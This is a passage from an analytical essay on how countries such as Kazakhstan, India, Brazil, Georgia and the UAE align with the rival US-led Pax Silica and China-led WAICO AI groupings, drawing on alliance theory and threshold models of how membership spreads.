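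The State Department had not sent the letter by 9 November, nearly three months after the leak, according to Alekeyev, and it could still change the wording. The leak warned all 35 governments without committing Washington to act. But such a threat becomes less believable the longer nothing happens, and a government using the formula above would gradually lower its estimate of *q*.

Carrying out the threat could also hurt the United States. The China analyst Rui Ma, cited by bne IntelliNews, said the approach might do Washington more harm than good, because other countries would come to see its supply chains as tools of pressure. That would matter most in countries that have minerals to sell and several possible buyers.

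### What Kazakhstan did next

Kazakhstan's government did not comment publicly on the letter, stayed in both groupings and kept working with China. On 18 August, four days after the leak, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform that would analyse scientific literature and help plan experiments. Eurasianet reported that the two countries were also working on DeepBas, a project to build AI models for managing water. Neither project looks like a reply to Washington, since agreements of this kind usually take longer than four days to prepare.

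American officials may have delivered their warning in person. At the end of August Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asian affairs, visited Astana, the Kazakh capital. He expressed concern that Kazakhstan had joined two "mutually exclusive" initiatives, according to a report by the news site Cronos.Asia, cited in Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026). His hosts' response is unknown. In September, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) found no public evidence that Washington had formally required Kazakhstan to choose between the two initiatives.

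Around the same time, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told China's state news agency, Xinhua, that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure". He added that Kazakhstan's approach matched China's. The Times of Central Asia points out that nobody has established a connection between these remarks and the letter. Tokayev also had other reasons to be agreeable, since he was speaking to a Chinese audience shortly before a regional summit.

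Kazakhstan has kept courting the Americans too. Alekeyev says it offers Washington a place to promote its norms for AI and offers Beijing an institutional presence. On 6 November Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan co-hosted a summit on AI security in Kazakhstan. The government also needs help from American companies, because Kazakh law makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content and American firms own most of the popular systems. Alekeyev is sympathetic to the policy of dealing with both powers and sees it as a way for Kazakhstan to shape rules that the leaders have not yet settled.

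The material gains are harder to assess. During Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 commercial agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion. Some involved Huawei, and others concerned a planned data-centre complex in Ekibastuz with a capacity of up to 1 gigawatt. But the parties to such agreements often spend less than they announce. China was also already one of Kazakhstan's largest investors, so Kazakhstan might well have got the same deals without joining WAICO.

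On the American side, The Times of Central Asia reported that a US-supported project to mine and refine tungsten in Kazakhstan was still moving forward a week after the leak, though that was too soon to show whether Washington would punish Kazakhstan. No public report has identified a contract, licence or investment that Kazakhstan lost for belonging to both groupings. Some losses would be invisible, such as a chip licence that took longer than usual or an investor who quietly chose another country.

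Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both groupings was not a mistake but that Kazakhstan probably hadn't expected the United States to object. He thought American pressure could easily backfire and doubted that Kazakhstan would choose Washington over Beijing on some issues.

So far, Kazakhstan has given up nothing for either leader, so it is hedging rather than bandwagoning. Its silence is sensible for a state that has heard about a warning but has not formally received one. If it abandoned WAICO now, it would offend a powerful neighbour to meet a demand that Washington might never make.

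A formal American demand to leave WAICO would test Kazakhstan's position more seriously, especially if it came with a threat to restrict chips, because the national supercomputer, Alem.cloud, runs on Nvidia processors. Kazakhstan could then try to negotiate a narrower promise, such as keeping Chinese equipment and staff out of any facility that uses advanced American chips. It has already tightened its controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and tracks their movement electronically, which would help it show that it was keeping the promise. The American government could accept this if it cared mainly about protecting its technology, but if it cared more about visible loyalty, it would still want Kazakhstan to leave WAICO.

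### What China asks of its partners

China publicly opposes making countries choose. After the leak, its embassy in Washington told the United States to stop sowing discord by asking countries to pick a side, and not to politicise trade and technology. Consistent with this, China evidently accepted a founding member of WAICO with American ties, since Kazakhstan had been in Pax Silica for three weeks when it signed the founding agreement.

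This tolerance also suits China's interests. In the example above, a state that can have only one supplier picks A, because A's technology is worth 10 and B's is worth 6. If it can have both, B keeps a customer it would otherwise have lost, so the supplier with the weaker offer prefers a rule that lets customers use both. China might become less tolerant if its own chips and models were clearly the best.

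China has been much less tolerant when it thought a partner's ties with the United States threatened its security. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system. China feared that the system's radar could reach into its territory. Chinese authorities closed dozens of stores owned by Lotte, the South Korean company that had provided the land, and stopped group tours to South Korea. Relations improved in October 2017, after South Korea said it had no plans to accept more THAAD batteries, join an American missile-defence network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan.

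China has made similar threats over trade. In April 2025, while many governments were negotiating with the United States over tariffs, its commerce ministry warned that it would retaliate against any country that made a deal at China's expense. A smaller state should therefore not assume that *r*, the chance of Chinese punishment, is zero. Signing Pax Silica's vague declaration seems safe, at least for Kazakhstan. Copying American export controls against Chinese chipmakers could be more dangerous, because it would do China measurable harm.

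China may also become more selective about who gets its technology. Xi has promoted open-weight models as an alternative for countries that cannot afford or easily get the leading closed ones. But his government is considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models, The Times of Central Asia reported. Such limits would give China something to withhold from uncooperative partners, but would also make Chinese models less useful as insurance against the United States.

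### Whether American–Chinese talks make hedging easier

The United States and China have opened a dialogue on AI, and Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Better relations could help states that hedge, because a leader that is working with its rival will find it harder to punish others for doing the same.

Japan's relations with China in the early 1970s show how quickly this can happen. For two decades Japan had followed American policy and recognised the government in Taiwan as China's. In July 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, and his officials told the Japanese government only shortly beforehand. Having changed its own policy, the United States could hardly insist that Japan keep the old one. Japan established diplomatic relations with Beijing in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did.

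A partner could make a similar argument about AI. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. If American companies may sell advanced chips to China, Kazakhstan can reasonably ask why it should not join a Chinese-led organisation that mostly offers training and discussions of standards.

But the two leaders can cooperate on the dangers of AI while still competing for customers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two major arms-control agreements, and within a few years they were backing opposite sides in Angola. Helberg has called market share one of the three fronts on which the United States must win the AI race. An agreement on handling AI accidents would not settle whose chips and models Kazakhstan should use.

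Good relations between the two leaders could make hedging less rewarding, because smaller states get better offers when the leaders are bidding against each other. If the leaders agreed to compete less, a hedger would face a lower risk of expulsion but might also receive fewer subsidies and smaller discounts. The leaders might also settle matters that affect smaller states without consulting them, much as Nixon did with Japan.

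The delay in sending the letter is weak evidence that talks have helped. The State Department might have held it back to avoid upsetting the Chinese before a summit, because it worried about losing access to Kazakhstan's minerals, or because it couldn't agree on the wording. Stronger evidence would be an American statement that partners may belong to both groupings, or a decision to go back to judging projects one at a time, as Helberg suggested in January.

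## Who joined the American and Chinese groupings, and whether joining spreads

By November 2026 more than 60 countries had joined Pax Silica or WAICO. Kazakhstan had joined both, but almost all the others had joined only one, which looks like two camps forming. If each new member makes others more likely to join, the camps could grow quickly, and a government that would rather wait might have to decide under pressure from its neighbours' choices.

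### The two lists

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Qatar and the UAE followed in January, India in February, Sweden in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May. Germany, Greece and the European Union signed on 23 June. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal signed on 26 June, and Italy on 31 July, bringing the total to 26 signatories. The usual figure of 27 includes the Netherlands, which takes part as a "non-signing partner". Some lists also count Estonia, which has observer status, as a signatory.

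WAICO grew much more abruptly. In the year after China proposed the organisation, no country formally announced its membership, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Then 29 countries signed on 16 July. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. By 3 November, China's planning agency put the total at 38, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026).

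It matters who the 38th member is because that country could be the second to join both groupings. Singapore is a possibility, since its Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told parliament that Singapore would consider its invitation. But in Alekeyev's November count, only Kazakhstan was in both.

WAICO's members have signed a treaty, but hardly any have ratified it. China became the first of the 38 to approve the agreement in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The other governments can still delay or quietly drop ratification without having to withdraw from anything.

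SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members of the Chinese grouping have nearly half of the world's population. National population figures add up to about 40 percent, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that total. The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration have about 30 percent of the world's population, more than half of it in India.

### What the members have in common

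The table leaves out the two leaders, the EU as an institution, the Netherlands and WAICO's 38th member.

| | Pax Silica (24 countries) | WAICO (36 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with the United States | 12 through NATO or a Pacific treaty; 6 more through the Rio Treaty | None through NATO or a Pacific treaty; Brazil through the Rio Treaty (Venezuela's status is disputed) |
| Region | Asia, Middle East and Pacific 10; Europe 8; Latin America 6; Africa 0 | Asia and Middle East 15, including Russia; Africa 13; Latin America and Caribbean 5; Europe 3 |
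| High income (World Bank, July 2025) | 18 | 3 |
| Main trading partner | China for Japan, South Korea, Australia and Chile, among others; the United States for Costa Rica and El Salvador; other European countries for most of Europe | China for Brazil, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam, among others; the EU for Serbia and Algeria |

Wealth and alliances distinguish members of the American grouping from members of the Chinese one much better than trade does. Chile joined the American grouping even though it sells more than a third of its exports to China. Half of Washington's partners already had a serious defence commitment from the United States. The Rio Treaty, a 1947 defence pact for the Americas, is a weaker tie that governments rarely use.

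The United States and China choose which countries to court, so membership alone doesn't prove that rich countries prefer the American offer and poor ones the Chinese offer. No African government is in Pax Silica, for example, but some may never have had the chance to join. And because most of America's treaty allies are rich, a list of this size can't show whether wealth or alliance matters more.

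Membership in older groupings also explains much of the pattern. Nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping led by China and Russia, joined WAICO, and the tenth is India. A government that had worked with Beijing for 20 years could sign because of that relationship, without a new view of AI. The small overlap between the two lists is also less striking than it looks, because lists of 24 and 36 countries drawn at random would share only four or five names.

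So governments mostly joined groupings led by countries they were already friendly with. The more informative cases are the countries whose earlier ties did not determine their choice, and those that signed a document requiring little of them and then went no further.

### Who stops as the commitments grow

American officials have put three documents in front of partners, each asking for a little more than a general statement of goodwill.

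| Document | Date | Signatories | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 governments | A "common purpose" and "shared vision" with the United States |
| Pax Silica declaration | From December 2025 | 25 countries and the EU | Non-binding intentions on investment, supply chains and protecting technology |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | Working groups to carry out some of those intentions |

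Officials signed the newest of these, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, at a Pax Silica meeting convened by Helberg. Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories recognised economic security as fundamental to national security. Working groups will deal with supply chains, innovation and unauthorised access to critical technologies. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that there will be five groups and no immediate trade restrictions. Members will therefore mostly have to supply officials' time and, presumably, some information about where sensitive technology goes. Membership would demand much more of them if the groups moved on to common export controls.

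*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names the nine partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. These were the first nine countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration alongside the United States, and none of them joined after February 2026. If Washington had picked nine of the 24 at random, the chance of getting this set would have been about one in 1.3 million.

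Alliance with the United States does not explain which states stopped short of signing. Five of the nine signatories have no defence treaty with it, while seven NATO members and the Philippines did not sign. Income explains slightly more, since India is the only signatory outside the high-income group, but Germany, Italy and Norway are rich and did not sign.

When each country joined may simply reflect what Washington wanted from it. Washington started with partners that make chips, chipmaking materials or AI systems, or that can pay for very large data centres, and added mineral suppliers and smaller economies later. The same preference could explain why the earliest partners went on to make bigger commitments. If so, Chile and Paraguay may have made smaller commitments because Washington did not invite them to make bigger ones, not because they refused.

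European governments may also have held back for procedural reasons, since they have to fit their technology rules to EU law. Media reports cited by Deccan Chronicle said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign too. As of 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still listed nine partners. If the Europeans sign within a few months, their absence meant little, but a long delay would suggest doubts about the content.

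The Dutch have the most obvious reason for doubt. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it also sells older models to China. Dutch officials and industry representatives have worried that more export restrictions would hurt the company. Agreeing to the same sentence about protecting sensitive technology could cost the Netherlands billions of euros in sales and cost El Salvador nothing. Because of this difference, which a count of signatures doesn't show, a country low on the ladder is not necessarily less committed than one higher up.

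### How one country's decision could affect the next

President Eisenhower warned in 1954 that if communists took one country in Southeast Asia, its neighbours would soon fall like a row of dominoes. Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder tested such beliefs in *Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991), a collection of historical studies they edited. Most of the contributors found the fear exaggerated, because a threatening power's success tends to alarm other states and make them resist it.

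The evidence from Southeast Asia is mixed. Communists took power in Cambodia, South Vietnam and Laos in 1975, but not in Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or the Philippines. In February 1976 the leaders of those five countries held the first summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to work more closely together.

Joining an AI grouping is less frightening than a communist takeover, so it may cause less of the alarm that keeps other countries from following. Governments might also follow others for reasons other than fear. Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call a network effect. A system for tracing chips catches more smugglers if more ports use it, and engineers can move between countries more easily if everyone builds on the same software. Joining is also somewhat safer when many others have joined, because a leader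 can punish one country for joining its rival far more easily than it can punish 40.

However, a grouping's growth can discourage other countries from joining. Chile and Argentina, for example, both mine copper and lithium. Each new mineral exporter in Pax Silica competes for the same American investment, so an existing member may get less and a latecomer may expect little. The leader also has less reason to offer benefits to the 30th member than to the third.

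In a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter showed that small differences in these thresholds can greatly change the outcome. His main example was a riot, but the reasoning also applies to states.

Suppose ten states will each join an organisation once it has enough members, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 joins on its own, which leads the state with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all ten are members. If the state with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first state would join, because every other state would be waiting for at least two members. An observer who saw only the results would think that the first group of states liked the organisation and the second disliked it, although nine of the ten states are identical in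 both.

This means a leader can expand its group at low cost. In the stalled group, it could offer one of the two states with threshold 2 a reward large enough to persuade that state to join second. The remaining eight would then join without a reward. The best country to subsidize may be an undecided one that others watch closely, even if its market is small.

A signing ceremony can achieve the same result without a subsidy. If the leader invites all ten stalled states to sign on the same day, and each can see that the other nine are ready, every state's threshold is met at once. Diplomats often work this way, asking privately who would sign if the others did and announcing an event when they have enough names.

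Departures can also spread. Suppose all ten states in the group with thresholds from 0 to 9 have joined, and each leaves once the number of other members drops below its threshold. If the state with threshold 5 leaves because the leader demands exclusivity, the state with threshold 9 has only eight other members with it and leaves too. The states with thresholds 8, 7 and 6 then follow, and five members remain. The State Department may therefore lose other members as well as Kazakhstan if it forces Kazakhstan to choose, though only if those members are paying that much attention to what Kazakhstan does.

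### What the dates show

If joining spread by itself, new members should arrive faster as membership grew, at least until few willing countries remained.

| Period | New Pax Silica signatories | New WAICO members |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | 0 |
| January to May 2026 | 7 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 1 | 37 |
| August to early November 2026 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of the eleven governments that joined Pax Silica in June signed on the same Friday, though they are spread across Latin America, Europe and Central Asia. They are unlikely to have finished deliberating on the same day by chance. The United States was also collecting endorsements for its AI Opportunity Statement that month. The jump in membership therefore probably owes a lot to the schedule of an American diplomatic push, even though it looks a bit like a cascade that has just passed a tipping point.

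The Chinese dates have a similar explanation. The founders signed on the eve of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists the agreement among the event's major outcomes. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, so they had an easy opportunity to sign, but most evidently didn't.

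The eight countries that signed two weeks later are more likely to have imitated others, since they had just seen 29 countries join. But two weeks is very little time to consider a treaty from scratch. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a joint event. Only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Diplomats already posted to Beijing signed for the other six countries, and their signatures look more like late paperwork than a sudden change of mind. In July, by contrast, deputy prime ministers had signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

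China still counts the latecomers as founding members. Offering that title for a limited time may have encouraged governments to join quickly, but they would then have been responding to the deadline rather than to other countries' choices.

The slow growth in summer and autumn is harder to reconcile with the idea that joining spreads. Pax Silica had 25 signatories at the end of June and gained only Italy in the next five months. WAICO gained one member in the three months after July. Bangladesh received an American invitation on 1 August, when Pax Silica was larger than ever, and had not signed by November. This plateau does not rule out an earlier cascade, since a cascade stops when no willing countries are left. But about 130 members of the United Nations belong to neither grouping, which is a large number for a cascade to have left out.

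Sweden, Finland and Norway best fit the idea that joining spreads. They joined Pax Silica about a month apart, without a common ceremony, and they watch each other's foreign policy closely. Finland and Sweden had applied to join NATO on the same day in 2022. But all three have similar economies and similar worries about Russia, so each might have signed without the others. Denmark shares many of these characteristics and has not joined.

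Better evidence would be a government that had said no and then changed its mind because its neighbours had joined. India comes closest.

### India

India was not among the countries that launched Pax Silica, and commentators and opposition politicians asked why. They could point to India's growing semiconductor industry and its other technology partnerships with the United States. The government signed on 20 February 2026, ten weeks after the launch. Being left out was clearly embarrassing, and some of the pressure to join came from seeing which countries had already joined.

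In early February, Trump also announced a trade deal that cut American tariffs on Indian goods. India signed the declaration during an international AI summit in New Delhi, which was a convenient occasion for both governments. The embarrassment may have affected when India signed more than its decision to sign.

India's deeper reason for joining is China. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border in June 2020, and 20 Indians died. Within weeks India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and it has restricted Chinese investment since 2020. India took these measures at some loss to itself, more than five years before Pax Silica existed. In Walt's terms, India is balancing against China, but it also hopes for chips and investment.

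India has also gone further than most. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose partners agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It has stayed out of WAICO, although it belongs to BRICS, the grouping of large emerging economies, alongside China, Brazil and South Africa. Fear of the United States is a less likely motive, but it can't be ruled out, because American tariffs on many Indian goods reached 50 percent in August 2025.

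### Argentina, Chile and Paraguay, and Brazil

Argentina, Chile and Paraguay joined Pax Silica on the same day, while Brazil, their largest neighbour, became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. This split suggests that neighbours' choices were not decisive in South America.

The split fits the political sympathies of the governments in office well. Argentina accepted an invitation to join BRICS in 2023. Javier Milei, an admirer of Trump, became president that December and turned the invitation down the same month. China was still one of Argentina's biggest customers, and Argentina's enemies had not changed. This resembles the pattern Steven David's theory predicts, in which a country changes sides because its ruler changes, although Milei seems to have acted more from conviction than from fear of a coup.

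Milei's government has gained a lot from American friendship. In October 2025 the US Treasury arranged a $20 billion currency swap to support the peso, and Trump suggested that the help depended on Milei's party doing well in that month's elections. The swap came before Pax Silica existed, so it can't have been a reward for signing, but it showed Argentina the value of good relations with Washington. The record supports profit as the motive for signing, though Argentina had also renewed part of a currency swap with China that April.

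Chile had more reason to be afraid. In February 2026 the United States revoked the visas of several Chilean officials over a proposed undersea cable to Hong Kong. A conservative president, José Antonio Kast, took office in March, and Chile signed in June. Fear of further penalties, hope of investment and Kast's own preferences could each explain the signing, and the timing is consistent with all three. The case for calling Chile's choice bandwagoning would be much stronger if it now cancelled the cable for good, because it would be giving up a Chinese connection.

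Paraguay gave up almost nothing by joining. It is the only South American country that recognises Taiwan, so it has no diplomatic relations with Beijing to endanger. It also has a large surplus of hydroelectric power that it would like to sell to data centres. Profit is its most likely motive, but joining hardly changed its alignment.

Brazil joined WAICO while expanding its dealings with China in cloud computing, semiconductors, digital infrastructure and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). China is Brazil's largest trading partner, so profit is enough to explain its decision to join. But the United States had also imposed 50 percent tariffs on many Brazilian goods in August 2025, partly in response to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. If Brazil moved closer to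 China in response to that pressure, it was balancing against the United States, at least mildly.

However, Brazil also belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development hosts and whose members include the United States. Brazil seems to want a say wherever other countries are writing rules, rather than turn away from Western institutions.

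### Kenya and Ethiopia

It would be surprising if Kenya joined a Chinese grouping. In 2024 the United States named it a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American arms but carries no promise of defence. That year Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion plan for geothermal-powered data centres in Kenya. But Kenya also owes China billions of dollars for a railway, and in 2025 it converted some of that debt from dollars into yuan to reduce the interest.

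Kenya stayed on good terms with China, a creditor, by signing WAICO, and gave up nothing visible in its relations with the United States. It faces no obvious threat from either leader, so its record is consistent with collecting benefits from both. Kenya would be hedging in the stricter sense if it stayed in WAICO despite American objections.

Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes Ethiopia's technology ministry as saying that membership reflects a growing commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. This statement is too general to explain why Ethiopia joined. The country's finances are more informative. China is its largest government lender, and Ethiopia has been restructuring its debts since it missed a bond payment in December 2023.

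The AI rewards are vague. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that China will fund 5,000 AI research projects in developing countries over five years, along with training programmes, whereas IANS described the 5,000 as training places. Either way, Kenya and Ethiopia could probably have had a share without signing. Profit is still the best explanation for Ethiopia's decision to sign, but it may be hoping for easier terms on its debt.

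### Serbia and Georgia

Besides Russia, the only European founders of WAICO were Serbia and Belarus. Serbia is a candidate for EU membership and does most of its trade with the EU, but it has a free trade agreement with China and was the first European country to operate Chinese medium-range air-defence missiles. China also has a veto at the UN Security Council and refuses to recognise the independence of Kosovo, which Serbia claims.

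Serbia therefore gets some diplomatic protection from China against third states, chiefly the Western governments that support Kosovo. Investment matters as well. Serbia may also have a domestic motive, since Belgrade has installed Huawei surveillance cameras and the government has faced large protests since late 2024. But Serbia bought the cameras years before the protests and before WAICO existed, so they are weak evidence about why it signed. Like Brazil, Serbia joins most groupings, and it hosted the GPAI's summit in Belgrade in December 2024.

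Georgia is the most interesting WAICO member because its position has changed so much. Russia invaded it in 2008 and still has troops in two breakaway regions. For years Georgia sought American protection and sent soldiers to Iraq and Afghanistan. Yet on 31 July its ambassador in Beijing signed the agreement to join WAICO, whose founding members include Russia.

Russia remained a threat to Georgia, but the ruling party, Georgian Dream, had quarrelled with the West. In November 2024 it suspended talks on joining the EU, and Georgian police broke up the protests that followed. The United States then suspended its strategic partnership with Georgia and sanctioned the party's founder, Bidzina Ivanishvili. Georgia had already signed a strategic partnership with China in 2023 and chosen a Chinese-led consortium to build a deep-water port on the Black Sea.

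Profit could explain the port, but it explains the wider turn less well, because Georgia risked its path into the EU, a far larger market for it than China. David's account fits better, because the party's leaders seem to fear losing power more than they fear Russia, and China does not criticise how they treat the opposition. This is an interpretation of Georgia's general direction, of which signing WAICO was a very small part. The interpretation would be stronger if a new government turned back to Washington while Russian troops stayed where they were.

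## The Gulf states

Six Arab monarchies lie across the Gulf from Iran: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. All of them let American forces use bases on their territory, and the richest also want American chips. A government can therefore side with Washington for protection, for chips or for both. The UAE and Saudi Arabia made their main AI deals before war with Iran broke out in February 2026, which helps to separate the two motives.

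### What each motive predicts

A Gulf government that aligns with the United States out of fear of Iran would move closer when Iran becomes more dangerous, whether or not chips are on offer. One that mainly wants access to chips would make concessions when American officials attach conditions to licences or investment. A government that is hedging would concede as little as it can and keep its Chinese suppliers wherever Washington tolerates them.

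Gulf states that side with the United States against Iran, their main threat, are balancing in Walt's terms, even though the United States is far stronger than Iran. Bandwagoning for safety would mean giving in to Iran by restricting American use of their bases and seeking terms in Tehran.

An earlier episode counts against the simplest version of the protection motive. In January 2022 the Houthis, a Yemeni movement backed by Iran, attacked Abu Dhabi with missiles and drones and killed three people. Emirati officials thought Washington was slow to respond. Within six weeks the UAE announced it would buy Chinese training jets and abstained from a UN Security Council vote on an American-backed resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The month before the attack, it had suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters, partly because the US objected to Huawei's role in Emirati mobile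 networks.

Danger thus seems to have pushed the UAE away from a protector it had begun to doubt. The offer of one of the best American weapons had not been enough to persuade the UAE to remove Huawei.

### How G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers

AI chips had more effect than the fighters. G42, the company at the centre of Emirati plans, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the company removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a seat on its board and gained the right to audit how it used the technology. Microsoft said a binding agreement with both governments backed the deal.

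The comparison with the fighters is not exact, because a company can replace its servers far more cheaply than a country can replace its mobile networks. But the timing also suggests that the motive was access rather than protection. The UAE had sent its ambassador back to Tehran in 2022, and Saudi Arabia restored relations with Iran in 2023, so when G42 gave up Huawei, the UAE needed protection less than it had for some years.

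In September 2024 the American and Emirati national security advisers endorsed common principles for cooperating on AI. Hussain, in *After ditching Chinese funding, UAE forges AI alliance with US*, noted that the UAE had also backed out of investments in Chinese technology firms under American pressure, but judged it unlikely to abandon AI work with China completely. He called this a "tech hedging strategy". His forecast was reasonable when Washington had not yet offered the UAE chips on a large scale.

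### From a promised campus to a first licence

The large offer came during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* set out an agreement for the two countries to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42 is building that data centre, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set a target of 200 megawatts in operation in 2026.

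The same week, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the UAE's chip purchases. According to Senate Banking Committee staff, the change let the country receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before.

The UAE accepted several conditions in return. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* promised regular audits and extensive physical and cyber protection for American technology. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, later reported that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Cutting ties with China goes well beyond protecting American technology, so the UAE was aligning with the United States as well as buying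 from it.

Chip exports were slow to follow. American officials held back approvals while they waited for firm Emirati investment plans, according to press reports that autumn, and they approved sales to American companies operating in the UAE before sales to G42. Six months after the announcement, the US Commerce Department, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the decision to 19 November.

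G42's 35,000 chips would use roughly 109 megawatts, a little over half of the first phase's capacity and about 2 percent of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts. This estimate assumes about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, based on Humain's expectation that about 27,000 Nvidia processors will need up to 84 megawatts. At that rate, using all 5 gigawatts would take around 1.6 million chips.

The UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026. That month Helberg also co-chaired economic talks in Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2026). In February G42 went further and proposed a system that would let American officials see continuously where its chips were and who was using them. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the system would use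 cryptography to track each token the chips process, instead of relying on occasional audits. Helberg called the steps voluntary and welcome in remarks quoted on the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* page.

Before the war began, the UAE had dropped Huawei from its main AI company, agreed to end AI ties with China, joined the American grouping and offered to let Washington see inside its data centres. It made each concession while waiting for chips or trying to secure more.

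### The war reaches the data centres

The United States and Israel began striking Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March its drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon said two in the UAE were "directly struck" and one in Bahrain was damaged when a drone landed nearby (Fortune 2026). The attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Services were still disrupted in September.

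Stargate UAE could have been the next target. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

Emirati officials responded by reviewing the design. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Underground sites, air defences, blast-resistant concrete and backup power were under discussion, and facilities with the most sensitive military data might go inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Combs (2026) reported in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* that Nvidia's Ruth Berry was equally reassuring in October.

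Siding with the United States had brought the UAE both protection and new targets. The Emirati government kept building a project that put American technology beside an American air base, and looked for ways to shield it. This suggests that it values the computing power highly, since a government that cared only about safety might have slowed the project. It may also hope that Washington will more readily defend a country with many American data centres, but the Amazon buildings did not deter Iran in March.

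Diplomacy on AI sped up after the war began. The May 2025 agreement had called for a joint working group within 30 days, but the group first met on 26 March 2026, about a month into the war. Before the meeting, Helberg said that "in light of current events" the group's work was "even more meaningful", The National (2026) reported. Emirati officials intended to use the meeting to deepen their alignment with American technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making", according to the State Department's account in The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). The meeting is the clearest sign that the two countries aligned more closely after the danger rose, although they were carrying out a plan made before the war.

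### What the UAE got for helping in the war

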